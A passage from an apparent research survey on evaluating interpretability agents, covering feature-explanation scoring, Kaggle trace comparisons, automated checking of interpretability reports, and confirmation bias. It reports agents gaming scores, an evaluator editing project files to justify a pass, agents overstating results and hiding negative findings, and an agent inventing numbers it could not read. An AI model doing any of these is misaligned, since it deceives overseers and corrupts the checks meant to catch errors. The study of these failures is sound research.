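SAE features allow a different test, because an explanation of a feature should predict which texts activate it. Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, shows a language model some texts that activate a feature, asks for an explanation, and then has a model use the explanation to make predictions. In "detection", the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tells the model to accept a passage only if every marked token fits.

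In a research mentoring programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied Delphi's weaknesses by examining its explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 explanations failed. Seven got the feature's scope wrong, seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 to fix these faults. It could write texts to test a hypothesis, look at weaker activations, steer the model and save notes. They also asked interpretability experts to explain features with Neuronpedia, where the experts could test their own prompts and steer the model. The table shows the average scores on the 27 features that all three explained.

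| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

On the full average, the experts were 16 points behind Delphi. The gap looks like 26 points in Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary because it compares the experts' detection score, 58%, with the full averages for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). The experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection and 20 on fuzzing, but less than two on the embedding score, which compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning.

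The agent also had an advantage because it could score its explanations and try again. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature and then rephrased its explanation 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. The experts, by contrast, wrote their explanations to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria for a good explanation, such as clear boundaries and coverage of edge cases.

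Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean explanation. Some of their results fit this. When one token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, the best explanations averaged 91.6%, while the experts scored 70.0%. For the most diffuse features, the best explanations averaged 76.7%, while the experts scored 59.5%. A ceiling could explain why even the best explanations scored lower on diffuse features, but not why the experts scored so far below the best explanations in both groups.

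### Do careful explanations lose points?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the experts' explanations were better but harder for the scoring model to apply. More than 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range, and these look much noisier than the strongest ones. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which may confuse the model.

Delphi explained one feature as the phrase "so far", and its explanation scored 97.5% on detection. The experts said the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Their explanation scored 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the experts', so a careful reader using the experts' explanation should recognise at least as many activating passages. It could lose points only through false alarms, and "thus far" and "to date" are too rare in ordinary text to cause many.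 Unless the test contained an unusual number of these phrases, the scoring model probably misapplied the experts' explanation.

A different problem is that detection tests only what activates a feature, so an explanation gets no credit for correctly describing what the feature does to the output. The experts said that another feature predicts a next token related to applications. Their explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

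A feature's input and output often have different meanings. *From Input to Output* introduces an agent that explains the input, the output and the connection between them, and scores each separately. One feature, for example, responds to words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable explanations of both sides, the input and output had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. Detection and fuzzing score only the input, so they would miss something in most of these cases and leave out much of what the experts were trying to explain, though the experts may still be wrong about some features.

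Scores for single features also vary a great deal, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They tested two other language models and calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that a feature's score never changes, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor reliability. When they reworded explanations without changing the meaning, the values for the two models were 0.82 and 0.93 with detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing. Some of the experts' fuzzing deficit could therefore come from how the experts phrased their explanations.

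With a new random sample of activating passages, the reliability of detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The 59% and 97.5% for "so far" might therefore differ a lot on another sample. Averages over many features vary less, so this noise is unlikely to explain all of the experts' deficit on detection.

There are also reasons to doubt that the experts' explanations were better. The experts described one feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and that explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the explanation held up in manual testing, but they report no blind comparison by independent readers. They also set the criteria that the experts tried to meet.

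The claim is convincing for features that are mainly about output and plausible for some explanations with several conditions, but unproven as a general rule. A direct test would give people the experts' and Delphi's explanations, without saying which was which, and ask them to predict activations on the same new passages. If people predicted better with the experts' explanations, the problem would be the scoring model.

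### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Check the experts' claims on new inputs before using them as an answer key. Record how often each claim holds, so that an agent can get credit for reporting that a head attends to the previous token 42% of the time.

2. Ask the agent's model and the judge what they already know. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes such a check, in which GPT-4o gave 30 answers for each published rating. Its average answers correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.21). But a model that fails to recall a result may still have seen it in training, so unpublished results or planted ground truth are safer.

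3. Make recall less useful. Renumbering the heads within a layer leaves the model's output unchanged but makes memorised addresses wrong. The judge should not see layer and head numbers at all. Tan and colleagues also disabled network access and kept the experts' features and the final test texts hidden from the agents.

4. Measure what guessing can achieve. Run the same model with the task description but no experimental results, and calculate the score for always giving the most common label. The agent's lead over these baselines is more informative than its raw score.

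5. Give both sides the same evidence, time and number of attempts. If the agent can see its score and revise its answer, the experts should be able to do so too. The ranking of original and refined explanations by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando was uneven in this way.

6. Match the test to the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict sentiment, steer sentiment, or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment. Each of these needs different evidence.

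7. Use difficult test passages that the explainer hasn't seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes activating examples from weak to strong and adds passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. Two language models write explanations, and each tests the other's.

8. Check the judge against people and a second model. In *From Input to Output*, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions about the link between input and output. Two researchers who couldn't see the judge's scores agreed with it on 95.0% and 92.5% of a smaller sample.

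9. Repeat the test with new samples and report every measure separately, including the variation between runs. Compare average runs with average runs, and best runs with best runs.

10. When the agent and the experts disagree, run an experiment for which their explanations predict different results. Haklay and colleagues did this for the supposed previous-token head, and the result favoured the agent.

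## Comparing how agents and humans work

Two agents can reach the same explanation through very different investigations, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* showed that scoring the explanation can hide the difference. Evaluating the process requires some idea of what good steps look like, which traces of skilled people's work could provide. The closest large comparison of human and agent traces comes from data-science competitions.

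### Human and agent histories from the same competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a data set. Many competitors publish their notebooks, including every version they chose to save. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,465 of these version histories from 134 competitions, with about 149,000 saved versions. They also ran two agent systems on seven of the competitions, for which they had 430 human histories.

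One system is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which edits a single working directory and keeps no record of alternative branches. The other, MLEvolve, builds a tree of solutions and works on several branches at once. Both used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The main comparison covers runs of up to twelve hours.

To compare the histories, the team defined a step as the change from one version to the next. For people, a version is a deliberate save. For Codex, it is a saved state that produced a competition entry, and for MLEvolve, it is a solution in the tree. The team merged identical neighbouring versions, which reduced one Codex run from 1,290 graded states to 16 versions. Each competition has its own scoring method, so the team compared results across competitions by percentile.

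Language models labelled what each edit did, its likely purpose and its size. People checked 100 of the purpose labels and agreed with 81% of them. Agreement was similar for human and agent work.

### What saved versions leave out

Human competitors may run experiments on their own computers, copy a public notebook or upload a tidied version at the end. In 21% of the 430 human histories, at least one version was nearly identical to someone else's code. Only 45% of human versions have a score, compared with about 99% of the agents' versions. People also had weeks to work on a competition.

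Yan and colleagues tested whether these differences explained their results. They repeated the comparison using only human versions with a score, then applied most of their selection rules for human histories to the agents. The main gaps remained, though some shrank. For example, debugging's share of edits was 11.4 percentage points higher for people than for Codex in the original comparison, and 8.0 points higher with only scored versions. Part of the remaining gap may be an artefact, because a bug that Codex fixes before it produces an entry never appears in its history.

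The human histories leave out work people did elsewhere, and no check can recover it, so the team treats them as evidence of how people work in public rather than as a model of ideal practice. Anyone collecting interpretability traces could avoid much of this problem by having people and agents use the same tools and logging every run.

### Changing direction and going back

The team calls an edit a "pivot" if it changes the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted on 25% of steps, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%. MLEvolve's frequent pivots did not improve its scores. If each of the three steps after a pivot counts as +1 for a better score and −1 for a worse one, people averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008.

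The exact percentages for the agents are uncertain. Codex's ten runs vary widely in length, and one contains 60% of the edits. The pivot rate across all Codex edits is 2.8%, but two runs with fewer than ten edits each had rates of 57% and 63%. MLEvolve's figure comes from only three searches. The safest conclusion is that Codex rarely changed direction in its long runs.

People also went back to approaches they had set aside. To detect this, the team compared summaries of each version's code. A version counts as a return if its overlap with an earlier version is at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least 0.1 higher than its overlap with the version just before it. Some version in between must also have an overlap below 0.5 with the earlier one.

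By this definition, 9% of the top competitors' eligible versions were returns, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never did in 344. At the top competitors' rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times.

Codex regained its lost score after 89% of setbacks, compared with 79% for top competitors, but it did so by adjusting its current solution. Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable record of their own earlier work, which would also address the memory problem that Goodfire described.

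However, the definition probably exaggerates the gap. An agent that seldom changes its approach has few abandoned approaches to return to. MLEvolve can also start a new branch from an old solution, but the team treated every path through the tree as a separate history, so this would not count as a return.

Revisiting earlier results matters in interpretability because later results can change their meaning. An agent might dismiss an attention head because ablating it had little effect. If the agent then finds backup heads that compensate for the ablation, it should reconsider the first head.

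### Similar habits with different effects

Many competitors build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Ensemble work made up 20% of Codex's activity but only 10% of the activity of people in the top 40%. Codex would therefore have scored above strong competitors on a checklist that covered only whether the agent used ensembles.

In 78% of its ensemble edits, Codex only changed how much weight each existing model had, while strong competitors more often added a new model. When people added or changed a model, the chance that their next version improved rose by 6.4 percentage points, whereas changing the weights lowered it by 5.8. Neither kind of edit made a difference to Codex's chance of improving.

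The number of ablations would be a weak measure of interpretability work for the same reason. An agent can ablate dozens of attention heads without running the one test that could disprove its hypothesis.

### A prompt based on human practice

Yan and colleagues then turned their findings into a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It lists habits for Codex to avoid, such as tweaking settings five times in a row, and practices to adopt that are common among high-ranking competitors. It also gives tips for each type of data and questions for checking progress. The program repeated the advice every 30 minutes. Like the written skills from ResearchTrails, the prompt required no training, but here the agent had to carry out the whole project.

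The team compared Codex with and without the full prompt and added two controls. One control kept the regular reminders but removed the planning advice, and the other gave Codex only one block of the advice. The team ran the same set-up twice where the table shows two scores.

| Competition | Better score is | Standard prompt | Reminders without advice | One block of advice | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
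| Question-and-answer quality | Higher | 0.371 | 0.388 | 0.372 | 0.429 |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.817 / 0.808 |
| Brain activity | Lower | 1.050 | 1.377 | 0.795 | 0.718 |
| Chest X-rays | Higher | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.542 | 0.877 |
| Credit card default | Higher | 0.023 | 0.022 | No result | 0.781 |
| Reading difficulty | Lower | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.505 / 0.517 |
| Transplant survival | Higher | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.670 / 0.680 |

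Scores improved in the first five competitions. In the last two, the changes were no larger than the difference of about 0.01 between repeated runs. The biggest gains came where Codex had started badly, such as on the X-ray task, where random guessing would score 0.5. Most set-ups had only one run per competition, so luck could have affected the results, but the controls also did badly on the X-ray and credit card tasks.

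In Yan and colleagues' results, reminders without advice beat the standard prompt by more than 0.01 in three competitions, although they write that this never happened. On essay scoring, the reminders account for more than half of the improvement. The full prompt still did best in all five competitions where scores rose, so the advice probably helped too. Neither control tests whether the advice had to come from traces. An experienced competitor could have written much of it, such as the tip to combine several types of model, from memory.

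The prompt changed some habits more than others. Codex changed the weights of existing models about a fifth as often as before, which brought it close to the top competitors. Its rate of small early edits rose from almost zero to slightly above the human rate. The prompt banned testing on a single fixed portion of the data, and Codex stopped doing so completely, although top competitors did it in about a quarter of their versions. A request to average predictions across several splits of the data had no effect, because Codex already did this at least as often as people.

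The prompt told Codex to move between validation, features, models and ensembles, but the agent's main type of work changed on only 2.2% of steps, compared with 13% to 14% for people and 7.1% for earlier Codex runs. Written advice seems to work best for habits with a clear target. Deciding when to switch between kinds of work is a better candidate for training on traces, though nobody has tested that here.

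### Checking interpretability reports against their code

Most interpretability experiments have no score like Kaggle's, but an evaluator can still check whether they support the report. *The Story is Not the Science* introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that runs on Claude Code and receives a project's plan, code, data and report.

It first checks that the conclusions match the recorded results and that the code follows the plan. A fresh agent then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and another compares the results. The system also tests whether the findings hold for a different model, new data or a related task. It marks each checklist item as a pass or a fail. The team ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

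The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half repeating known results and half exploring open questions. The other 10 came from human researchers' papers. Three experts from the team divided up the projects and used the same checklists. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the experts had missed.

Some of the agents' reports were seriously misleading. In one, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed IOI circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, ablating the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. An agent working on acronyms reported a correlation that the rerun did not reproduce, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*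 describes a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on a list.

The 51 extra failures may include some false alarms. An item counted as failed after one bad run out of three, which makes failures more likely, and some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant, but the experts did not. The experts rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they belonged to the team that built it, so ratings from independent reviewers would be stronger evidence.

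The experts also found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect on a translation task as its average effect over all tasks. But MechEvalAgent was right in a case where an expert criticised an unexplained switch to another model. The code showed that the switch happened only if the original model failed to load.

The full system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could read only the report or couldn't run the code. Early versions sometimes misused their access to the code by editing the project's files to justify a pass, so the team had to restrict which files the evaluator could change.

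MechEvalAgent also saved time, usually taking under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. For human projects, however, the team had to reconstruct the plan from the published paper, so the evaluator could not tell whether the researchers had changed their plan. A human trace would contain the original plan and make the comparison fairer.

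### What agents' traces add to success rates

Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, collected 558 traces of AI agents working on scientific tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and research literature. There are no human traces, but the collection shows how differently agents with similar results can behave. Three of the models attempted the same 124 tasks:

| Model | Success rate | Steps with an error, per task | Most common kind of error |
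|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.6% | 0.08 | Reasoning (83.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.3% | 0.4 | Reasoning (72.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 2.5 | Misuse of tools (66.7%) |

The success rates, which come from a judge model, are too close to separate the three. The error counts suggest that Claude had much more trouble with its tools. A developer could use this to decide whether to simplify the tools or improve the model's reasoning.

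The data on reasoning errors are less reliable, because Bansal and Balaji's software detected errors by searching for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct". An agent that openly corrects itself therefore appears to make more errors than one that ignores the problem. In interpretability, the same method would penalise an agent for acknowledging that it had used the wrong baseline.

Simple counts also failed to predict success. Bansal and Balaji trained several models on features such as the number of steps, tool calls and errors, and none did better than always guessing the most common outcome. The traces are short, with a median of two steps, so longer investigations might give clearer results. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that fewer errors or more tools mean better research.

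In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how the steps in agents' traces relate to each other. They had a language model mark each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief, then link the ones that depend on each other. Agents left at least one claim untested in 53% of traces, ignored evidence in 68%, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind current models.

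Without human traces of the same tasks, it is hard to know how bad these figures are. Longer traces also contain more chances to make a mistake. A researcher who overlooks 2% of results would miss at least one result in 64% of investigations with 50 results (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The share of results that an agent ignores would therefore be a fairer measure than the share of traces in which it ignores at least one.

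In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier successful attempt. One or two good steps were enough to help with routine workflows. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they started with almost the whole solution. Showing an agent the start of a good investigation may therefore do little to teach it how to continue.

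### When is a difference from human practice a fault?

An agent can follow human steps closely and still do poor work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 48 people and four agent systems on 16 office and technical tasks. Agents and people shared 83% of their main steps, almost the same as the 84% for people who worked without AI, yet the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up the numbers and put them in a spreadsheet, which looks much like doing the job properly when only the main steps are compared.

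In TraceML too, the comparison depends on how finely activity is categorized. In broad categories, Codex was about as close to top competitors as groups of competitors were to each other. The differences appeared only in finer categories, such as whether an ensemble edit added a model.

Some human habits also come from human limits. People in the office study often reread their instructions, perhaps because they couldn't remember all the details. An agent with the instructions in its prompt may not need to. The study also found that 24.5% of human workflows involved AI tools, and that people who handed whole tasks to AI worked very differently from those who did not. This is another reason to mark which steps in a human trace came from an AI assistant.

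In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. A process score based on resemblance to experts could have penalised it for the differences that made it more efficient.

A difference between how agents and humans work is more likely to be a fault in the agent if it leads to worse results or leaves a conclusion unsupported. MLEvolve's frequent pivots count against it because they brought no gain on average, and making up data is a fault even if the answer is right. It is less clear whether Codex's failure to return to old approaches is a fault, and only an experiment could show whether returning would help. A developer could give the agent a searchable history, keep everything else the same, and measure whether it solves more problems with planted ground truth than it did before.

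Correlations among people can't replace such experiments. Competitors who changed ensemble weights more often tended to finish higher, even though their next version was less likely to improve after such a change. Strong competitors may simply have had better ensembles to adjust.

### Process measures for interpretability

An interpretability agent should get credit for steps that make its explanation more trustworthy, whether or not an expert would have taken them. The measures below are proposals based on the failures described so far. Each is a proportion, so longer investigations don't automatically score higher.

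| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses tested | Share of main claims tested against a named alternative that predicts a different result | The agent may choose an implausible rival |
| Causal checks run | Share of causal claims backed by a completed intervention and a suitable control | Backup components can hide a real effect |
| Claims backed by code | Share of claims that a fresh run of the code reproduces | The code may run the wrong test correctly |
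| Response to contrary evidence | Share of contrary results that lead to lower confidence or a follow-up test | The agent may overreact to noise |
| Unfavourable results reported | Share of unfavourable results in the log that the report mentions | Minor failures can crowd out important ones |
| Abandoned ideas reopened | Share of dropped hypotheses reconsidered when new evidence supports them | Someone must judge when the evidence is strong enough |

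For the first measure, the predictions in a trace can show how useful a test was. If a result has probability a under the hypothesis and b under its rival, |a − b| is a simple score. In the earlier invented example of a head that copies names, the test with ordinary nouns would score 0.6 (0.9 against 0.3) and the test with names 0.05 (0.9 against 0.85). An agent could exaggerate its predictions, so a judge who sees the plan but not the result should estimate the probabilities too. The human raters in Khan and colleagues' study similarly judged whether a test could support or refute a hypothesis, without considering whether the hypothesis was right.

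A causal check also needs the right control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model can contain information, or its output can change when that information is changed, even if the model doesn't use the information as a researcher claims. A test of whether a head transmits a name's position should therefore change the position but keep the name the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, notes that ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the information across many components, so null results also need careful interpretation.

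Software could check more claims if agents stated them in a standard form. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes listing the components, connections, interventions and numerical results behind each claim, so that a program can recompute the results. A claim such as "this head copies names" would then point to a particular experiment and result.

Responses to contrary evidence are harder to judge from ordinary traces. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that records its confidence in each hypothesis before and after testing. If the agent rarely abandons its first hypotheses, they may be good or its tests may be too weak. Testing the agent on planted targets where the obvious hypothesis is false would help distinguish these explanations.

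An evaluator can also tamper with the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests that remove or reverse the data behind the right answer. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit for the original answer, often after noticing that something was missing. In an interpretability version, an evaluator could swap the results for two attention heads and check whether the agent's explanation changes.

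The measures should be reported separately. Suppose an agent makes ten claims, six of them causal. It tested only two of the ten against a rival explanation, five of the six causal claims have proper interventions, and a fresh run reproduces nine of the ten. The first three measures in the table would be 20%, 83% and 90%. Their average, 64%, would hide how few claims the agent tested against a rival explanation.

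Before using the measures, a developer should calculate them for several experts and agents working on the same planted targets. The experts' results would show the normal range, and because the answers are known, the developer could check which measures predict correct explanations. Any measure that doesn't would need another justification, such as making reports easier to check. A measure needs further tests before it is used as a training reward, because an agent may pursue it and neglect the task, as Circuit Detective's agent did with its bonus for ablations.

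## How human biases pass into agents and how to test for them

An expert's trace records both skill and habits, and some of those habits lead to wrong explanations, as when the data scientists over-trusted their charts. An agent that learns from such traces may pick up the bad habits along with the skill. In interpretability, one common result is an "interpretability illusion", an explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect what the model computes.

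### Habits that mislead interpretability researchers

Confirmation bias takes several forms. *CogBias* (2026) lists testing only cases where a hypothesis predicts success, reading ambiguous evidence as support, and selective recall.

Activation patching can mislead researchers who look only for confirming results. Suppose a researcher believes that a direction in a model's activations carries a piece of information, patches that direction, and sees the output change as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can happen even when the model doesn't normally use the direction, because the patch can activate a pathway that is usually dormant. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that such effects are almost inevitable and are simply facts about how networks work. Even if that is right, the predicted change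 doesn't show which pathway the model normally uses.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found no full falsifiability test in any of them. Three included a partial check of how much their conclusions depended on their assumptions. The audit can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, one person coded them, and the standard was strict. For example, the audit lists the IOI paper as having no full falsifiability test, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that exposed gaps in their own circuit.

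Another habit is to interpret a neuron by reading only the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a language model from Google. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the inputs came from Quora. Its top examples from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels showed people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

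Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether they were seeing top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, and 14% of the random samples. Random directions therefore produced real patterns about as often as neurons did. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the apparent meaning of a neuron or direction changes with the data set.

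*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to checking explanations only against strongly activating inputs. This check can't detect when an explanation is too broad, because even a label as vague as "English text" would fit every top example.

Ranking features by importance can mislead in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines models in which one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in activations. On average, 47 of the 50 most important SAE features had no match in a separately trained SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who studied only the top-ranked features would mostly be describing features specific to one training run.

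Convenience affects what people study. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different random start. The IOI study is an example, and it covers only attention heads. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) warns that the available technology may end up determining which questions researchers ask.

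Researchers also tend to prefer tidy explanations. Two teams published conflicting accounts of the algorithm that small networks had learned for combining elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Each account seemed credible on its own. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both teams had missed and used it to bring the two accounts closer together.

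Several different explanations can fit a model's behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. People like a single coherent explanation, so they may stop at the first one that fits.

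Publishing only successes is the hardest of these habits to measure, because unpublished failures can't be counted. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats the criticism that the field's achievements may be "cherry-picked". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* notes that negative results and replications exist in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never see them.

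### Routes from people to agents

Human biases pass into agents most directly through imitation. If experts usually read the top ten examples and stop, an agent trained on their traces with SFT learns to do the same.

Choosing which projects to include in a dataset introduces bias before training begins. ResearchTrails, for example, covers only projects that ended in a conference paper. An agent trained on it would see dead ends that people recovered from, but no projects that should have been dropped entirely.

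A reward for similarity to human decisions strengthens common habits, because an agent earns little by proposing a control that few people run.

Pretraining affects an agent's biases whatever the developer does later, because the data includes much of the interpretability literature. Claude Opus 4.1 could name most of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit from memory. It has presumably also absorbed the assumptions behind that literature, such as which components are worth studying. Adding careful traces may counteract those assumptions but doesn't erase them.

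A belief stated in the prompt can also steer an agent. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, using agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs on a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Agents with the same question got the same data, and all were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

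Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration increased support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it reduced support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes, so the agents could find support for their beliefs in noise.

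In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent saw almost the same negative estimate. The first treated it as evidence, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Both responses can be good practice, which makes the bias hard to see in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and in 31 of 40 cases, most of the human experts assigned to the report agreed.

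Putting an expert's trace in an agent's prompt could have the same effect if the trace reveals what the expert expected to find. The experiment used social and medical data, so the size of the effect in interpretability work is unknown.

### Confirmation bias and selective reporting in agents

Psychologists have studied confirmation bias since 1960 with a number game. A person sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will learn that the triple fits, but it fits both rules, so the test can't show that the guess is wrong.

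Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar games to language models, most of which now perform well below the best models. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Those that more often tested triples their guess ruled out also solved more games. Among models that reason at length before answering, prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

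The team then used SFT to train Qwen3 models on tests produced with one of these prompts, including tests from games the model never solved. After training, the models did better even without the prompt. They also improved on a different puzzle, about which objects switch on a machine, though less than untrained models did with the prompt. This is good evidence that traces can teach an agent to test its ideas better and that the habit can carry over to a new task. However, the traces came from models rather than people, and both puzzles give clear yes-or-no answers, which interpretability experiments often don't.

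Newer models differ widely. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) detected no confirmation bias in Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 but found an effect of 15 percentage points in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had an effect of 42 points, but its effects in the test's other two conditions were about as large, so the figure may not reflect confirmation bias in particular.

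Selective reporting persists in strong models. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight agent systems attempt 100 tasks from published science. A judge agent then read all the logs, code and reports. In 78.1% of the 800 investigations, the agent overstated its results and concealed negative ones. In 82.5%, it found a serious flaw in its own work and still reported the original conclusion. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, though Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes the unrevised flaws. Agents ran all the investigations, so the figures don't show whether people would have done better.

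*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured selective reporting by agents using simulated data with no real effects. A single test planned in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Both this kind of request and a reward for interesting explanations encourage selective reporting.

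### Why keeping only correct traces does little

Training only on traces that reached the right answer can still teach an agent bad habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of traces are careful and reach the right answer 80% of the time. The rest are careless but still right 60% of the time, because the obvious guess is often correct. About 64% of the traces that reached the right answer would then be careless.

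Of every 100 traces, 24 are careful and right (30 × 0.8) and 42 are careless and right (70 × 0.6). If the developer keeps only these 66, the careful share rises from 30% to just 36%. The filter also discards six careful traces that reached a wrong answer. RL that rewards only the final answer has the same weakness, since it reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a well-tested conclusion.

A filter improves the mix only if careless traces fail it much more often than careful ones. The table compares some alternatives, again with invented pass rates.

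| Filter | Careful traces that pass | Careless traces that pass | Traces kept out of 100 | Careful share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100 | 30% |
| Right answer on an ordinary problem | 80% | 60% | 66 | 36% |
| A reviewer approves the steps | 90% | 20% | 41 | 66% |
| Right answer where the usual guess is wrong | 60% | 10% | 25 | 72% |

If the developer used problems where the usual guess is wrong and also had a reviewer check the steps, about 18 traces would remain and 92% of them would be careful. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes don't depend on whether the answer is right. But a reviewer who knows the answer may be more forgiving of a trace that reached it.

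Repeated success on ordinary problems is a slow way to identify careful analysts. With the same rates, an analyst would need to get 11 answers right in a row before the chance that they were careful passed 90%, and only about 9% of careful analysts would do so.

### Severe tests

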